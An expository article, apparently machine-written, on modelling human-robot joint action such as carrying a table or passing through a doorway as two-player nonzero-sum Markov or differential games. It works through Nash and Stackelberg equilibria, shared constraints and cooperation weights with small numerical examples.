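# Two-player nonzero-sum games as a model of joint action between a human and a robot

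## The background: one decision-maker, then two

A two-player nonzero-sum game is a mathematical model of two decision-makers who act on the same situation, each trying to keep its own cost low. "Nonzero-sum" means that the two costs need not cancel out, so a change that raises one player's cost may raise the other's, lower it, or leave it the same. Control engineers worked out much of the theory in the late 1960s. Roboticists now use it for tasks that a person and a robot carry out together, because each one's result depends on what the other does and their goals may differ slightly.

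Suppose a person and a robot are holding opposite ends of a table in the middle of a room. The person would like it by the window. There is a radiator under the window, and the robot's designer wrote a cost function that penalises covering radiators, so the robot's cost is lower if the table ends up along the far wall. Neither can move the table alone, and both lose time and effort while they pull in different directions.

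Robots already do work of this kind. *Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (2025) describes a humanoid that carries boxes, carts and stretchers with a person and infers where to go from the force the person applies. The person and the robot can also disagree about where to go. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) describe a robot that carries a table with a person and may try to guide them towards moving it in the opposite direction from the one they first preferred. In *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025) plan for a person whose preferred path conflicts with the robot's. Their robot leads by default and switches to following once a measure of the person's stubbornness passes a threshold.

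Psychologists call such tasks joint action. In *Joint action*, Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006) give a working definition that covers any social interaction in which two or more people coordinate their actions in space and time to change something in their surroundings. Carrying a heavy object together is one of their first examples. They propose that success depends on the abilities to share representations of the task, predict the other's actions, and work out the combined effect of one's own actions and the other's. The philosopher Butterfill (2017) points out that this notion is broader and simpler than the shared intentional agency that philosophers usually discuss. The broader notion suits the table-carrying example because two carriers who disagree about the destination are still acting jointly.

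Sebanz and colleagues review one experiment that is close to a game. Knoblich and Jordan asked participants to keep a circle on top of a moving dot that turned abruptly at the edges of a screen. In the joint condition, one participant had a button that sped the circle up and the other had a button that slowed it down. Pairs gradually learned to anticipate each other, but they performed as well as a single person with both buttons only when a tone marked each press, so that each partner could hear the timing of the other's actions. Each partner had a separate set of actions, but both controlled the same object and wanted to keep the same error small.

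### One decision-maker

The easiest place to start is with the robot alone. Suppose the table is on castors, so the robot can drag it without help, but half the time the castors jam and the table doesn't move. Each attempt costs 1. Leaving the table by the window costs a further 3, and leaving it by the wall costs nothing more.

This is a small Markov decision process, or MDP. The *state* $s$ is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, which here is whether the table is in the middle, by the window or by the wall. The *action* $a$ is what the decision-maker does, here dragging the table towards one spot or the other. The *transition* $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$, and the *cost* $c(s,a)$ measures how undesirable it is to take action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on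 the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action if the rule is random. The *value* $V(s)$ of a state is the lowest expected total cost that any policy can achieve from there. Because a process may never end, theorists usually discount later costs, multiplying by another factor of $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for each step into the future. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman) suggests interpreting $\gamma$ as the probability that the process continues after the current move. In the table example, the dragging is sure to end eventually, so $\gamma$ can be 1.

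The Bellman equation ties the values together. The least expected cost from a state is the cost of the best action now, plus the discounted average of the least costs from wherever that action may lead:

$$V(s) = \min_{a}\Big\{ c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big\}$$

With the table by the wall the value is 0, and by the window it is 3. If the robot always drags towards the wall, its expected cost $V$ from the middle satisfies $V = 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 V$, which gives $V = 2$. Always dragging towards the window gives $V = 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 V$, or $V = 5$, so the robot should drag towards the wall, and the value of the middle is 2. A computer can find the same number by value iteration, which starts with a guess and repeatedly corrects it. Substituting a guess of 0 for $V$ on the right-hand side of the first equation gives 1, substituting 1 gives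 1.5, and further repetitions give 1.75 and so on towards 2.

Littman notes that every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and stays the same over time. A single decision-maker therefore never needs to choose actions at random, but this guarantee does not hold when there are two decision-makers.

Littman and most roboticists use rewards to maximise, while control engineers tend to use costs to minimise. The two are equivalent, because a reward is a cost with its sign changed. The examples here use costs.

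### Two decision-makers

Adding the person back as a second decision-maker leaves the states unchanged but changes the actions, transitions and costs. The human and the robot each have their own action set, and they choose at the same time. The transition depends on both choices, $P(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)$. Each player also has a cost function, $c_H(s,a_H,a_R)$ for the human and $c_R(s,a_H,a_R)$ for the robot, which may depend on both players' actions. The result is a two-player Markov game, which mathematicians more often call a stochastic game. An MDP is the special case in which one of the players has a single action in every state.

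For the table, say that it moves only if both pull the same way, that it then reaches the spot half the time as before, and that otherwise it stays put. Each attempt costs each player 1. The window costs the robot a further 3 and the wall costs the person a further 3. If both follow the simplest policies, their expected costs from the middle (the person's first, the robot's second) are:

| | Robot always pulls to the window | Robot always pulls to the wall |
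|---|---|---|
| Person always pulls to the window | 2, 5 | no end to the costs |
| Person always pulls to the wall | no end to the costs | 5, 2 |

A player's *best response* is the policy that minimises that player's own cost while the other's policy stays fixed. Fixing the robot's policy turns the person's problem back into an ordinary MDP, because the robot's choices become part of the transition probabilities. If the robot always pulls to the wall, the person's cost is 5 for going along and 6 for holding out for one attempt first, so going along is the best response.

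A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies, each a best response to the other. Write $J_H$ and $J_R$ for the players' expected total costs and $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ for their policies. The starred pair is a Nash equilibrium if, for every alternative $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$,

$$J_H(\pi_H^*, \pi_R^*) \le J_H(\pi_H, \pi_R^*) \quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi_H^*, \pi_R^*) \le J_R(\pi_H^*, \pi_R)$$

Both always pulling to the wall is one such pair, and both always pulling to the window is another. There is also an equilibrium in randomised policies, in which each pulls towards its own preferred spot with probability 2/3 at every attempt and has an expected cost of 6. To check this for the person, suppose the expected cost is 6. Pulling to the window costs 1 now. With probability 1/3 the robot pulls the same way, and the expected remaining cost is $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 6 = 3$. With probability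 2/3 the table does not move, and the expected remaining cost is 6. The total is $1 + 1 + 4 = 6$. Pulling to the wall gives $1 + \tfrac23 \cdot 4.5 + \tfrac13 \cdot 6$, which is also 6, so the person cannot do better by changing the probabilities, and by symmetry neither can the robot. If they had agreed at the start on either spot, one would have had an expected cost of 2 and the other 5, so both would have done better. Starr (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, warns against calling a Nash solution "optimal" because the definition rules out only gains that one player could make alone, not gains that the two could make together.

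A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the outcome when one player, the leader, commits first, anticipating the follower's best response. A robot that could credibly commit to pulling to the wall would have a cost of 2, since the person's best response is to go along. If the person committed first, the table would go to the window. Starr makes the same point with a couple who would rather be together than apart but disagree over whether to go to a football game or a fashion show. Whoever announces a choice first gets it. He adds that disclosing one's strategy in advance helps in some nonzero-sum games but not all. Choosing between Nash and Stackelberg therefore partly means making a claim about who can commit, and roboticists differ on which to use. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) favors Nash on the ground that a Stackelberg game gives one player an unfair advantage.

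Three terms describe how the two players' costs relate. In a *common-cost* game both players minimise the same cost, as they would if the robot adopted the person's costs. The best plan is then for both to pull to the window, at a cost of 2 each. In a *zero-sum* game one player's cost is the negative of the other's. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) models the person this way for safety, as someone trying to maximise the robot's cost. In the table example, such a partner would always pull against the robot. *General-sum* games include both extremes and everything between them. The original table game lies in between, since both players want to finish quickly but rank the two spots in opposite orders.

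Even if the robot adopts the person's costs, the two can still settle on the worse plan. Suppose both expect to pull to the wall. Each then incurs a cost of 5, and either player would raise its own cost to 6 by deviating for one attempt, so the worse plan is also an equilibrium. Nikolaidis and colleagues say that most real problems have several equilibria even when the two rewards are identical, and that without some signal it is impossible to predict which one the players will choose.

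Working models replace the two spots with continuous positions. Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility*, simulate a person and a robot carrying a three-metre payload, one at each end. Each player's basic cost adds up the squared distance from that player's own target and a multiple of its squared acceleration. Neither basic cost includes the other player's position. Two constraints couple the players: the ends must stay about three metres apart, and no part of the payload may cross an obstacle. The two targets are also three metres apart, so the players agree on the destination and only have to settle how much of the effort each one bears on the way.

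### Where the model came from

Shapley introduced stochastic games in *Stochastic Games* (1953), four years before the arrival of Markov decision processes (MDPs), the one-player model they appear to extend. Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), call his model the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley proved that, for two players with opposed payoffs, the game has an equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. Fink later extended this result to several players with general-sum payoffs, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

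Control theory came to nonzero-sum games by a different route, through differential games, in which the state changes continuously in time. Rufus Isaacs began the study of these games in 1954, and the papers that followed mostly concerned pursuit and evasion, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Starr, then at Harvard and interested mainly in economic competition, objected that a zero-sum game leaves no room for mutual interest. He extended optimal control, the continuous-time relative of the MDP, to several controllers with different objectives. In this setting, "solution" no longer has a single meaning. *Nonzero-sum differential games* (Starr and Ho, 1969) discusses three candidates: the Nash equilibrium; the minimax solution, in which each player guards against the worst the others could do; and the noninferior solution, in which no player's cost can fall without another's rising.

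Littman brought the model to machine learning in 1994. Learning algorithms of the time treated any other agent as a fixed part of the environment, and he wanted one that could cope with an adaptive opponent. He tested his on a simple soccer game played on a four-by-five grid. A clever defender can block any deterministic attacker forever, so a good attacker has to randomise. The paper covered only the zero-sum case. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman explains that he had hoped to have results on general-sum games by the next deadline. He wrote several more papers on them and still thinks it "not really clear that the general sum setting can be meaningfully solved."

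*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) gives the clearest statement of the game for human-robot interaction. The state includes the states of the world, the robot and the human. Each player's reward depends on the state, both players' actions and parameters that the other player may not know, and each player sums its reward over a fixed number of steps. Dragan then gives three reasons not to assume that people solve this game. Computing the solution is intractable. When the rewards differ, there will be many equilibria, and the robot could not tell which one the person had in mind. Even without these problems, solving the game would be a poor description of how people make everyday decisions.

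Dragan and her collaborators therefore gave their robots simpler models of the person. In one, the person shares the robot's reward and plans perfectly. In another, the person shares the reward but considers only the present step, like someone who picks up a mug with the most comfortable grip and then has to change grip to put it on a shelf. For driving, where the rewards differ, they assumed that the person takes the robot's plan as given and computes a best response, which makes the person the follower in a Stackelberg game.

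## Deciding whether a game is needed, and writing it down

Solving a game takes more work than solving an MDP and can give several solutions, so a designer should first check whether a simpler model of the person is enough. That depends mostly on whether the person would behave differently if the robot behaved differently.

Suppose a person and a robot reach a doorway from opposite sides at the same moment, and only one of them can fit through at a time. At each step, each either goes or waits, and they choose simultaneously. If both go, they collide, which costs each of them 10. If only one goes, that one pays nothing and the other pays 1. Either way the encounter is over. If both wait, each pays 1 and they get another step, unless time has run out, in which case each pays a further 5. With one step left, the costs are (the person's first):

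| | Robot goes | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| Person goes | 10, 10 | 0, 1 |
| Person waits | 1, 0 | 6, 6 |

The simplest model treats the person as a moving obstacle. The robot predicts the person's path without considering how its own actions might affect it, then plans around that path. If the robot predicts that the person will walk straight through, it waits and expects a penalty of 1. If the person waits too, and the robot keeps making the same prediction, both are still waiting when time runs out. With two steps available, each incurs a penalty of 7.

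A second model gives the person a fixed policy, which stays the same whatever policy the robot adopts. The person may still react to the robot, because the state can include the robot's position. For example, the person may step aside when the robot comes within a metre. In the doorway, a fixed policy might be to go with probability 0.5 at every step, against any robot.

Only the remaining model needs a game, because it treats the person as a player who has their own objective and chooses a policy in light of the robot's.

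### Why a fixed policy leaves the robot with an MDP

Write $\pi_H(a_H \mid s)$ for the probability that the person takes action $a_H$ in state $s$. Averaging the robot's cost and the transition over the person's actions gives

$$\bar c_R(s,a_R) = \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s)\, c_R(s,a_H,a_R), \qquad \bar P(s' \mid s,a_R) = \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a_H,a_R)$$

These two functions define an MDP. The averaged transition is a probability distribution because it is a weighted average of distributions, with weights that add up to 1. It depends only on the current state and the robot's action, because the person's rule uses only the state and the two players choose at the same time.

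It remains to show that every robot policy costs the same in this MDP as in the game. Let $V(s)$ be the robot's expected cost in the game from state $s$ when it follows the policy $\pi_R$. Then

$$V(s) = \sum_{a_R} \pi_R(a_R \mid s) \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s)\Big\{ c_R(s,a_H,a_R) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_H,a_R)\,V(s')\Big\}$$

Doing the sum over $a_H$ first turns $c_R$ into $\bar c_R$ and $P$ into $\bar P$:

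$$V(s) = \sum_{a_R} \pi_R(a_R \mid s)\Big\{ \bar c_R(s,a_R) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a_R)\,V(s')\Big\}$$

This is the equation for the cost of $\pi_R$ in the MDP. It has only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, and also when the number of steps is fixed, since we can then compute the cost backwards from the last step. The two costs are therefore equal, so the best policy in the MDP is the robot's best response in the game. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) proves the same result for any number of players. Since every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, the robot never needs to randomise against a partner whose policy is fixed.

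If the person goes through the doorway with probability 0.5, the robot's expected cost of going is $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. Waiting adds a cost of 1 whatever the person does, and half the time it leads to another step. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $1 + 0.5 \times 5 = 3.5$ at the last step and $1 + 0.5 \times 3.5 = 2.75$ one step earlier. Each additional step halves its distance from 2. Every state has a single value, and the robot should wait in all of them.

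The person may also act on memory, provided the robot tracks the same history. Zhu and Lin show that if the person's rule depends on the last $K$ steps, adding those steps to the state produces an MDP again. Leaving them out can raise the robot's average cost. Suppose the person alternates between going first and yielding, and each meeting lasts one step. A robot that keeps no record sees someone who goes half the time, so it always waits, at an average cost of 3.5. A robot that remembers who went first at the previous meeting can go when the person is due to yield and wait otherwise, at an average cost of 0.5.

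When the robot cannot observe everything it would need to record, the problem is a partially observable MDP, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, and the robot has to infer part of the state from what it sees. It has this problem with strangers. If half the people who use the door always go and the other half always wait, the average is again 0.5, but anyone who waited at the first step will wait at the second. With two steps, the robot should wait once and then go, for a cost of 1. If it waited at both steps, its cost would be 1 with those who always go and 7 with those who always wait, an average of 4. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026), which presents a method for training game-playing agents, treats a partner drawn from several policies in the same way, and recovers an MDP by assuming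 that the state already contains the relevant history. That history can grow without limit. Zhu and Lin prove that the best response to a partner of unknown type may need more than any fixed length of memory, and that computing it is hard.

### When the person responds

All of these results assume that the person's policy does not depend on the robot's. In the doorway, the robot that solved its MDP always waits. People who use the door every day will notice this, and their best response is to go every time. The robot then loses 1 per person, which is less than it had planned for, so its records contain no sign of a problem. But ten people in a row will delay it by ten steps. If people expected the robot to go, they would wait and it would lose nothing by going, whereas the MDP assigns going a loss of 5.

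In the extreme case, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem, the planner finds no safe way forward and the robot stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that this definition is too narrow, because a robot can misjudge people's pace long before it stops. It can be too cautious, like an autonomous car creeping across an intersection, or too aggressive, like a robot that merges too quickly into foot traffic. The paper cites one study in which performance got three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not freeze until the density reached 0.55.

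Predicting people more accurately does not solve this on its own. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports an argument that a robot without a model of cooperation could freeze even if it knew everyone's exact path, because it would not expect anyone to make room. Dragan describes cars that treat other drivers as obstacles and so never merge onto a highway, or get stuck at four-way stops. When her group's car planned using a model of a driver who responds to it, it sometimes merged in front of people, expecting them to slow down. At an intersection where it preferred the other driver to go first, it backed up a little, which made it safer for that driver to go.

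A robot can account for a person's reactions without solving a full game. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) describes the usual method as "predict then plan", in which the robot fixes its prediction of the person and then optimises its own actions. This takes little computation but leaves out how the person would react to each plan. *CARE* (2026), on a robot that transports loads under human guidance, reviews planners that predict the person's behaviour separately for each action the robot is considering. This captures reactions to the robot's actions, which may be enough for a short encounter, but it misses people who change their policy because they have learned what sort of robot it is, unless the predictor's training data include that kind of learning.

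The full game covers this too, but the robot's problem no longer has a single value. With one step left, the doorway has three equilibria. In two of them, one player goes and the other waits, with costs of (0, 1) or (1, 0). In the third, each player goes with probability 0.4. The expected cost of going is $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ and that of waiting is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 6 = 4$, so neither player can lower its expected cost by switching, and the expected costs are (4, 4).

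In an MDP, the Bellman equation passes one value back from the last step to the step before. In this game there are three candidates for that value, one for each equilibrium of the last step, and the choice between them affects every earlier step. If both players will randomise at the last step, waiting together one step earlier costs each of them $1 + 4 = 5$. If the person will go at the last step, waiting together costs the person only 1 and the robot 2. The earlier step has three equilibria in each case, so there are nine over the two steps, and the robot's expected cost ranges from 0 to about 3.6 across them.

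Garrido-Merchán concludes that there is no canonical Bellman update for several players. The two extremes, zero-sum and common-cost games, are easier. Each state has one minimax value in a zero-sum game and one lowest joint cost in a common-cost game. Several pairs of actions may achieve that lowest cost, though, so the players can still fail to pick matching ones. Between the extremes, the designer has to choose an equilibrium as part of the model, and the choice helps only if the person follows the same equilibrium.

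Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, use symmetry to select an equilibrium. Their model, Sequential Chicken, closely resembles the doorway example. A pedestrian and a vehicle approach a crossing point, and each picks a slow or a fast speed on every turn. The value of each pair of positions is the equilibrium value of a two-by-two game, whose entries are the values of the possible next positions. Giving both players the same utilities ensures that there is exactly one mixed equilibrium. According to the survey *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), the original version of the model had its own selection method, called meta-strategy convergence.

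Soni and Fox had 27 people each walk 20 times across the path of a small vehicle that used this model to choose its speed. In states where the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian eventually went first 57% of the time and the vehicle 43%, so people do give way to a vehicle that sometimes refuses to. Their probability of yielding also rose as they got closer, much as the model predicts. But it would have risen in the same way if they had been following a fixed rule of yielding more often at short range, so the fit does not show that they were playing a game. To tell the two apart, one would have to change the vehicle's policy and see whether people's yielding changed with it.

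A designer can use the same test. A fixed policy estimated from data describes how people behaved around whatever robot was there when the data was collected. It is good enough if the new robot will behave like the old one, or if people barely take the robot into account. It is least reliable when people meet the robot repeatedly and gain by getting it to yield.

### Writing down the game

The *state* has to contain enough information that the next state depends only on it and the two actions. Pustilnik and Borrelli's payload carriers choose accelerations, so their state includes velocities as well as positions, because two carriers in the same place at different speeds will soon be in different places. The state should also include whatever the person reacts to, such as who went through the door first last time. If something is missing, the person looks more random than they are, and the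 robot guards against variation that it could have predicted.

The list of *actions* may leave out things that people do. In Sequential Chicken, neither player can stop completely or steer. The model gives a pedestrian within a metre of the vehicle about a one-half chance of yielding, but almost everyone who got that close yielded. Soni and Fox suggest that people may depart from optimal play, or that the mismatch may come from how the model divides space and speed, since its slowest action is one box per turn. At least one participant also left the straight path. A robot that relied on the model at that range would underestimate how likely people were to yield, and would give way more often than it had to.

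*Time* can be discrete or continuous. In discrete time, each player commits for a whole step without seeing what the other has just chosen, so the step length reflects an assumption about how quickly people and robots react to each other. Too long a step makes the robot leave unnecessary margins, while too short a step makes it count on reactions faster than people can manage. Soni and Fox's vehicle made a decision every half second. They point out that if the boxes were very small and both players knew each other's positions exactly, there would be no game, because one player would always be slightly closer and should simply win. The game arises because each player is unsure where the other is. Continuous time suits forces on a shared object, since both players feel them at once, and it allows the use of differential game theory.

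The *horizon* is how far ahead the players plan. Pustilnik and Borrelli use ten steps of a tenth of a second, apply the first action, and solve the game again. A short horizon causes problems when an important cost falls just beyond it. Suppose the person in the doorway goes with probability 0.2 and one step remains. Going costs the robot 2 on average, and waiting costs $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 6 = 5$. A planner that leaves out the penalty for running out of time calculates the cost of waiting as 1, so the robot waits until time runs out and incurs the penalty.

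The designer also has to decide what each player knows. Most of the simple examples give both players complete information, including each other's costs. In *Experimental Analysis on Collaborative Human Behavior in a Physical Interaction Environment* (Shintre, 2020), pairs of people pushed a virtual couch towards a goal. In one condition both knew the goal but not each other's cost functions, and in another they had different information about the goal. Players can also differ in what they know about their surroundings. In *Safe Human-Robot Collaborative Transportation via Trust-Driven Role Adaptation* (2022), a person and a robot carry an object past obstacles, and each has detected only some of them. If the robot's model assumes that the person sees everything the robot sees, the robot will mistake a pull towards an obstacle the person hasn't detected for a preference for that route.

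Most *costs* combine an error term, which measures how far the result is from what the player wants, with an effort term. Shintre describes the general form as a set of features, each weighted by its importance to the player. Only the ratios of the weights affect a player's choices, because multiplying the whole cost by a positive constant doesn't change the best response. (The scale matters once one player's cost includes some of the other's.) If the robot's model gives the person's effort too little weight, the robot will expect the person to do heavy work they would rather avoid.

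Even a single term can be hard to interpret. Soni and Fox measure everything in seconds, so the penalty for a collision is the amount of time a player would give up to avoid one. The vehicle planned with a penalty of 100 seconds, based on earlier studies, but 3 seconds best fit the pedestrians' behaviour. That is surely too low for being hit by a car. The participants knew that a safety operator could stop the vehicle, which was moving at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the term also covered near misses that only invade someone's personal space. A designer who used 3 seconds as the penalty for a real collision would build a vehicle that risks hurting people to save a little time. Soni and Fox propose separate penalties for collisions and near misses in future models.

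### Shared constraints

Some requirements work better as limits than as costs. For example, the two carriers have to stay about a payload's length apart, even if either would prefer to go elsewhere. This is a *shared constraint*, meaning that what each player may do depends on what the other does. A *generalized Nash equilibrium* is a pair of plans in which neither player can lower their own cost by switching to another plan that satisfies the constraints.

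These games can have a continuum of equilibria. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2025) works through an example that can be pictured as a person and a robot sharing a workbench one metre long. The person takes $x$ metres and wants all of it, with cost $(x-1)^2$. The robot takes $y$ metres and wants half a metre, with cost $(y-\tfrac12)^2$. The shared constraint is $x + y \le 1$. Suppose the person has 0.8 metres and the robot has 0.2. Both want more, but neither can take more while the other's share is fixed, and neither wants less. This split is therefore an equilibrium, and so is every other split of the full metre that gives the person between 0.5 and 1 metres.

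To pick one of them, Pustilnik and Borrelli use Lagrange multipliers. A player's multiplier for a constraint is the rate at which that player's cost would fall if the constraint were slightly looser. At 0.8 and 0.2, the person's multiplier is $2(1-0.8) = 0.4$ and the robot's is $2(0.5-0.2) = 0.6$. The standard approach, the *normalized* equilibrium, requires the two to be equal, which gives the person 0.75 and the robot 0.25. They allow the multipliers to differ, in the ratio $\alpha$ for the person to $1-\alpha$ for the robot. The equilibrium is then

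$$x = 1 - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad y = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}$$

so as $\alpha$ approaches 0, the person gets the whole bench and the robot does all the giving way.

Equal multipliers can lead to odd behaviour, even though they sound fair. In another of their examples, three cars race in two lanes, and the third car wants to help the first by blocking the second. In the normalized equilibrium, the third car drives forward out of the second car's way, to its own detriment, when it could have stayed where it was.

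In December 2025, Pustilnik and Borrelli applied the idea to the simulated payload, with $\alpha$ as the person's share of responsibility for maintaining the payload's length and avoiding obstacles. When both players followed the game's solution with $\alpha = 0.05$ and no obstacles, the person walked straight to the target and the robot took a longer route. With an obstacle in the way, equal responsibility gave the person a complicated path, which Pustilnik and Borrelli thought nobody could follow reliably in real time, while the low value of $\alpha$ gave a much simpler path.

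They also simulated an uncooperative person, who headed for the target with random disturbances and did not react to the robot. Over 200 runs for each setting, the robot kept clear of the obstacles throughout in 59.5% of runs at $\alpha = 0.5$ and in 75% at $\alpha = 0.05$, with slightly less effort at the lower value. The robot did worse at $\alpha = 0.5$ because equal responsibility left part of the avoidance to the person, who did none.

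This is good evidence that a robot should not count on help it will not get, but weaker evidence for using a game, because the person in these runs was in effect a moving obstacle. A planner that only predicted the person's path might have done as well, and Pustilnik and Borrelli did not compare their robot with one. A quarter of the runs failed even at the best setting, and the tests involved no real people. If a real partner were willing to help avoid a collision, a very low $\alpha$ might send the robot on detours that the person could have made unnecessary with a small step.

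### The load example

A much smaller game has no constraints and only one step. A person and a robot push a load along a line, the person with force $h$ and the robot with force $r$. A negative force pushes the other way. The load ends up at position $x = h + r$. The person wants it at 1 and the robot wants it at 0, and each also pays for its own effort:

$$c_H = (x-1)^2 + h^2, \qquad c_R = x^2 + r^2$$

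Neither cost includes the other player's effort, but each depends on the other player's force through $x$.

Predicting the person's force first and then planning the robot's goes wrong even in this example. If the robot does not push, the person's best force is $\tfrac12$. A robot that treats this as fixed will push back with $r = -\tfrac14$, which minimises $(\tfrac12 + r)^2 + r^2$, and will expect the load to end up at $\tfrac14$ and its own cost to be $\tfrac18$. But a person who feels that push has a new best response, $h = \tfrac58$. The load ends up at $\tfrac38$, and the robot's cost is $\tfrac{13}{64}$, over 60% more than it expected. If both keep adjusting to each other, they push harder by smaller and smaller amounts, and their forces converge to the game's Nash equilibrium.

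## Setting the degree of cooperation between the two cost functions

At that equilibrium the person pushes with a force of 2/3 and the robot pushes back with 1/3, because each minimises only its own cost. The designer can make the robot more cooperative by adding some of the person's cost to the robot's cost function. The designer has to assume how much weight the person gives the robot's cost, since it is only possible to estimate how far people will inconvenience themselves for a robot.

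### A common part and a conflict part

Every pair of costs is the sum of a part that the two players share and a part on which they are directly opposed:

$$J_H = S + D, \qquad J_R = S - D, \qquad\text{where}\quad S = \frac{J_H+J_R}{2}, \quad D = \frac{J_H-J_R}{2}$$

Both players gain when $S$ falls, but when $D$ falls, the person gains exactly what the robot loses. The game is a team problem if $D$ is zero everywhere and a zero-sum game if $S$ is zero everywhere. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, base a theory of bargaining on this split. A shorter version, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), adds that the split is unique. Adding and subtracting the first two equations shows this, because the results determine $S$ and $D$.

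The split depends on the units used for each player's cost. If the robot's cost is always exactly twice the person's, the two players rank every outcome the same way, but $D$ is $-J_H/2$ instead of zero. Kalai and Kalai avoid this problem by measuring both players' payoffs in money. A designer who wants to add a person's discomfort to a robot's battery use has to choose an exchange rate between the two first, and a different rate gives a different amount of "conflict" in the same situation.

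Once the units are settled, the simplest way to vary the degree of cooperation is a single weight $w$ on the other player's cost:

$$J_H = c_H + w\,c_R, \qquad J_R = c_R + w\,c_H$$

The common part is then $\tfrac{1+w}{2}(c_H+c_R)$ and the conflict part is $\tfrac{1-w}{2}(c_H-c_R)$. Raising $w$ gives the common part more weight and the conflict part less. The conflict part is zero at $w=1$, each player is self-interested at $w=0$, and the common part is zero at $w=-1$.

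### The load example from full cooperation to opposition

For the load, setting the derivative of each player's cost with respect to its own force to zero gives

$$h = 1-(1+w)x, \qquad r = w-(1+w)x$$

Adding these and using $x = h + r$ gives the position of the load at the Nash equilibrium:

$$x = \frac{1+w}{3+2w}$$

The table shows the results for five values of $w$. The last three columns give the players' own costs, $c_H$ and $c_R$, without the weighted terms, so the rows can be compared. Figures are rounded.

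| $w$ | Person's force $h$ | Robot's force $r$ | Position $x$ | Person's own cost | Robot's own cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| −0.5 | 0.88 | −0.63 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.45 | 1.78 |
| −1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The load hardly moves between $w=1$ and $w=0$, but the total nearly doubles. Most of the increase is effort that the players spend cancelling each other out. The cheapest way to hold the load at $x$ is for each to push with $x/2$, and any difference between the two forces is waste:

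$$h^2 + r^2 = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(h-r)^2}{2}$$

Subtracting the two equilibrium conditions gives $h - r = 1 - w$. The wasted effort is therefore $(1-w)^2/2$, which is 0 under full cooperation, 0.5 under self-interest and 2 under exact opposition. Under exact opposition, both players' efforts reach their largest magnitudes in the table, but the load does not move.

The robot's own cost is higher under full cooperation ($w=1$) than at $w=0.5$, because at $w=1$ it helps to push the load away from its own target. Kalai and Kalai address this kind of imbalance with payments. In their Sacrifice game, one player can decline, which leaves both with nothing, or give up \$1 so that the other gains \$3. Under their solution, the player makes the sacrifice and receives \$2 from the other, so both end up \$1 ahead. In general, they find the best outcome of the common part, split it equally between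 the players, and then adjust the shares by the value of the conflict part, which measures who would come out ahead if the players competed.

For the self-interested load game, the lowest common part is 0.30 for each player. The conflict part is worth 0.50 to the robot, which has the stronger position because the load starts at its target. The person should therefore have a cost of 0.80 and the robot −0.20. To reach these costs, both push with 0.2 and the person pays the robot 0.40. Both do better than at the Nash equilibrium, where their costs are 0.89 and 0.22. But a person has no obvious way to pay a robot, and Kalai and Kalai concede that assuming payments rules out many important applications. They also offer the solution as advice to an arbitrator and don't claim that people behave this way. For human-robot work, splitting a game into common and conflict parts is more useful for seeing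 how much of it is conflict than for solving it.

### Roles instead of weights

Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet (2012), in *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors*, start from the roles that people take when they move something together. Neuroscientists had found that a person moving alone behaves roughly as if minimising a sum of error and effort. Jarrassé and colleagues extend this to two people, or a person and a robot, by varying whose error and whose effort each one counts:

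| Behaviour | One player minimises | The other minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activity | its own error and effort | its own error and effort |
| Competition | its own error and effort, minus the partner's error | the same, with the players exchanged |
| Collaboration | both players' errors, plus effort | the same, with the players exchanged |
| Master–slave | (master) its own error and effort | (slave) the master's needs, with nothing for its own effort |
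| Education | (student) its own error and effort | (teacher) the student's error, plus the teacher's own effort |

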